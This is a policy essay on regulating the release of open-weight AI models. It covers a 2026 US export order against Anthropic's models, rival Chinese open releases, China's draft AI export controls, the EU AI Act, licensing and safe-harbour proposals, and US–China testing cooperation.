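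The department lifted the restrictions in two steps. In late June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

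The order stopped Anthropic within hours but did not bind anyone else. The next day Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that allows almost any use, and advertised that businesses anywhere could run it on their own hardware. Lawfare thinks the timing was deliberate, although Z.AI must have begun training the model before the order. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, rated GLM-5.2 almost as proficient as Mythos at finding software flaws. For 18 days, the American government blocked a model whose developer could filter requests and ban users, while anyone could download a fairly close substitute that its developer had no such control over.

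### What an export order can still reach

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, an order on 12 June could have closed the download page, but people in many countries would already have had copies. American export rules also generally exempt technology that its owner has made public. President Biden's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced models but kept this exemption. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that the exemption gave countries outside Washington's group of closest allies a reason to favour open models, because published weights were not controlled. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

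Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Governments could target the websites that distribute weights, for example, though an American order would not reach foreign sites or file-sharing networks like the one that spread LLaMA.

Governments could exert more control over the largest models through cloud companies. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about twenty advanced processors, which few people own, so most would have to rent them. A government could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent that much hardware, but the companies cannot easily tell which model a customer is running. The rule would also miss people running small models, as well as criminals and governments with their own machines.

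Chips are the only one of these chokepoints that works before a model exists. In a statement that Anthropic published in July, Dario Amodei argued that Chinese companies could not build more powerful models than American ones without American chips, and that the United States should therefore stop selling them the chips. A chip ban does not need a developer's consent, which is a big advantage when the least cautious developer would never agree to restraint. But it slows careful developers as much as careless ones, and it has no effect on models already in circulation, which people can run on chips already sold.

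AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the chip controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around the restrictions. A Just Security essay on technological competition with China says export controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed once open releases and developer networks have spread innovation around the world. Even so, the extra time may be enough for a defender who needs five months to patch a system.

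### The July letter and Amodei's reply

In July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, reports suggested that some American officials wanted to bar companies in the United States from using Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and other organisations responded on 24 July with a joint letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

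The letter's signatories defend open weights on economic and security grounds. They argue that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without paying to train them, create competition among developers, cloud providers and chip suppliers, and free customers from dependence on one provider. On security, they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that more people can find and fix flaws in a model they can examine. They add that closed models can also fail or be misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

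The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights after publishing them, but they oppose prohibition and want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

That phrase is the weakest part of the letter, since proof of harm from open weights would come too late to stop the release. The letter supports evaluation and adversarial testing but doesn't say developers must do either before publishing.

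Amodei replied within four days. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He said that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. Open release has little effect on that risk, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret.

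The letter argued that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, but he thought the opposite was at least as likely. His example was biology, where attackers might move quickly but defences take years. The letter's examples come mainly from software, so each claim could be true in its own field. Even in software, the evidence is mixed. Hugging Face's use of an open model during an attack supports the letter, but the backlog of unrepaired flaws from Project Glasswing does not.

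Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He took no position on whether open models would turn out to be riskier, and said that tests should be used to find out.

Both sides stand to profit from what they recommend. Nvidia sells chips for running models, so it gains when thousands of organisations run their own. It would also lose sales under the chip ban Amodei wants, which the letter does not discuss. Hugging Face distributes open models, and Mistral and several other signatories publish them. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups that can build on these models cheaply. Microsoft's interest is less clear, because it also sells closed models and was a launch partner in Glasswing.

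Anthropic sells hosted access to its models, and a Chinese developer with fewer chips is a weaker competitor. Amodei also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of another company's model. Such a crackdown would protect Anthropic's investment. Mandatory tests would add little work for Anthropic, which already runs many of them, while developers that cannot add safeguards after release would find them hardest to pass. These interests don't make either argument wrong, but they do mean that neither side should write the tests or set the pass mark alone.

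The two positions differ less in practice than the publicity suggested. Neither includes a ban, and both include targeted measures against illegal copying of closed models. The letter's policy would leave release decisions to each developer. Amodei's would restrain the least cautious developer only if that developer's government took part, and he accepted that the tests would have to be global and include China.

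### What Beijing has done so far

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so China's government has more power than any other to restrict open release at the frontier. On 17 July President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but he also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. Earlier that month, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, says the options went as far as barring public release. Officials also considered treating leaks of model technology as offences under the National Security Law and restricting funding for start-ups, according to RANE.

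Beijing has supported open weights partly because Chinese companies are short of computing power. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, add that open models give Chinese chipmakers something to design their products around. These reasons would weaken if China obtained enough chips or took the lead.

On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of malware generators and of the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data, and would restrict exports of flaw-finding tools, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

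In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce explained how the rules would apply to models. The table lists the answers on AI technologies in the restricted category.

| What a Chinese company does | How the draft treats it |
|---|---|
| Offers foreigners hosted access through an app, website or API | Not an export of the model |
| Runs the model in its own data centre abroad | Automatic licence |
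| Publishes the technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Needs an export licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The American order of June treated hosted access as an export, while American rules exempt published weights. The Chinese draft exempts hosted access and covers publication in principle, but the spokesperson said the automatic licence would allow export almost as soon as a company applied. A company facing a slow licence application for one foreign customer could therefore publish the model for everyone instead. The draft may repeat the perverse incentive of Biden's diffusion rule, at least for restricted technology. Prohibited technology gets no such licence, so the effect depends on whether officials classify a general model with strong hacking skills as prohibited.

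The ministries also plan to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. The threshold would then rise as technology advances, as it does when developers judge marginal risk against the latest models.

One part of the scheme took effect immediately. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) requires companies to register before they license a listed technology for use abroad or transfer its ownership, and to name the recipient, country, purpose and expected price. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so the scheme initially relies on the judgement of the developer that wants to release. Because the form asks for a recipient, it also suits a sale much better than a public download.

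By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster for this. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that the weights of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 became public that month. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 November.

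Some American analysts expect China's open releases to end. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, described the draft as a sign that Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models may be changing. Two weeks before the draft, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that the most powerful Chinese models would probably not remain freely downloadable. Observers have made this prediction since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, but the releases have continued.

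Beijing has acquired better means of stopping a release, but so far no Chinese company is publicly known to have had one blocked. A serious attack on Chinese systems that used a Chinese open model might change that quickly. AsiaOne reports that Mythos's hacking abilities already worried Beijing, and China's enemies can obtain a published model as easily as anyone else.

### Tiers, licences and safe harbours

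Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards a tiered system. Companies could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. Concordia AI and Z.AI proposed similar zones, but a tiered law would move the final decision from the developer to the state. Such a law would leave most models alone, which limits the burden it imposes. The main difficulty is the boundary between tiers, because developers would have an incentive to score just below it. CNAS also warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, officials will sometimes approve a model that then spreads worldwide.

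An American licensing law would face a constitutional problem. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case for protecting model weights may be weaker, since hardly anyone can learn anything by reading them. But researchers publish and study weights, so careful drafters would allow for the possibility that courts might protect them.

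The Supreme Court set out suitable safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, the censor had to go to court and prove that the law did not protect it, and the court had to rule promptly. Under similar rules for AI, an agency might have 30 days to object to a release and would have to persuade a judge to block it. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could publish.

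The faster a model loses value, the more of its benefit is lost to a 30-day review. If a year's delay makes the benefit worth 10% less, a 30-day delay reduces it by about 0.9%. If newer models halve the benefit every six months, the same delay reduces it by about 11%. A drawback of the deadline is that an understaffed agency that misses it allows a permanent release by default.

A safe harbour would reward developers for testing their models instead of forbidding release without tests. A developer that passed agreed tests and published the results would be protected from some lawsuits over what other people did with its model. A company that expects open release to cost it $50 million in lawsuits would have a strong reason to take tests that cost $5 million. A foreign company with no American assets might expect lawsuits to cost it only $1 million, so it would skip the tests and publish anyway.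 Safe harbours therefore work best on developers that already fear being sued. They also leave victims of misuse with one less party to seek compensation from, unless the law sets up a fund for them.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already covers open models. It exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose "systemic risk". The act presumes such risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

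A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it reads. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used all its 405 billion parameters and read about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold. The larger version of gpt-oss uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token. By the same formula, it would have to read more than 300 trillion tokens to cross the line. Yet OpenAI considered that model risky enough to spend weeks trying to make it dangerous. The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, which helps with efficient models, but it has to notice them first.

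The act applies to any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can order a company to withdraw or recall a model. If a model's weights are open, a recall can do little more than remove official copies and discourage European businesses from using it.

A company with large European sales has good reason to comply with EU rules, but a developer with few European customers could leave the market, and Europeans might still download its model from elsewhere. The EU therefore has its best chance to influence a release beforehand, with developers that want European business.

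### Testing on both sides of the Pacific

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier AI developers. AsiaOne reports that the two governments have so far agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and that in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible, because an engineered disease would threaten China too.

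The earlier model of the unilateralist's curse gives a rough idea of why coverage matters. Suppose five developers have a harmful model. Four cautious developers each misjudge it and publish 16% of the time, while a more tolerant fifth publishes half the time. Without tests, the chance that at least one publishes is 75%. Now suppose mandatory tests independently stop four out of five harmful releases by any developer they cover. Testing only the four cautious developers lowers the chance to 56%, testing only the tolerant one lowers it to 55%, and testing all five lowers it to 21%.

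Each government could test its own developers' models against a shared standard and give the other the results, so neither would have to let foreign inspectors into its companies' laboratories. If a developer then published the weights, the other side could download the model and repeat the tests. This would expose cheating, but too late to recall the model, so the threat of losing chips or market access would have to deter cheating. Hosted models would be harder to check, because a company can change them at any time.

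Sharing tests is difficult because a thorough test of whether a model can help build a weapon contains information about building weapons, which neither government would want to hand over. They could start with shared standards for software, where tests can use old flaws that are safer to share.

Even a successful agreement would leave out some developers. Mistral publishes models from France, and Lawfare reports that the city of Rio de Janeiro released its own open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, two days after the June order. Few such developers could train a frontier model from scratch, but they can modify one published by someone else.

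The table compares the proposals with the June order.

| Measure | Whom it binds | How a government enforces it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June export order | One named company | Licence requirement | Legitimate users and defenders lose access |
| Tiered release | Developers in one country | Review before frontier releases | Developers aim just below the line |
| Licensing with court safeguards | Developers in one country | A court order within a deadline | Delay, and release by default if the agency is late |
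| Safe harbour | Developers that fear lawsuits | Protection for those that pass tests | Victims have fewer parties to sue |
| EU AI Act | Companies that want European business | Fines and withdrawal from the market | Testing costs, and some models may skip Europe |
| US–Chinese testing | Most frontier developers | Each government tests its own companies | Rivals share sensitive information |

### A central decider can also be wrong

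All the proposals except the safe harbour give a public body some power to stop a release, and that body can make mistakes. If five developers in the model need approval from one regulator whose judgement is as good as theirs, a harmful release requires errors by both the regulator and at least one developer, so its probability falls from 58% to about 9%. But the regulator also blocks 16% of beneficial releases, almost all of which would go ahead without it.

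Bias makes a single regulator much less useful. If lobbying makes it overrate every release by one unit, it approves the harmful release half the time, and the chance that the release goes ahead rises to 29%. If fear of blame makes it underrate every release by the same amount, it blocks half of the beneficial ones. Majority voting on a panel would reduce random errors but not a bias that all its members share.

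Outsiders could not tell whether the June order reflected good judgement. It may have had a sound technical basis, but the government published no reasons for them to check. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

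Published criteria and a right of appeal would help a developer that had been wrongly refused more than they would help the public after a wrongful approval. A company that loses a licence has lawyers and a strong motive to sue, whereas the people an open model might harm seldom know about the decision in time to contest it. A licensing law could let an independent testing body appeal against an approval on their behalf before the developer publishes the weights.
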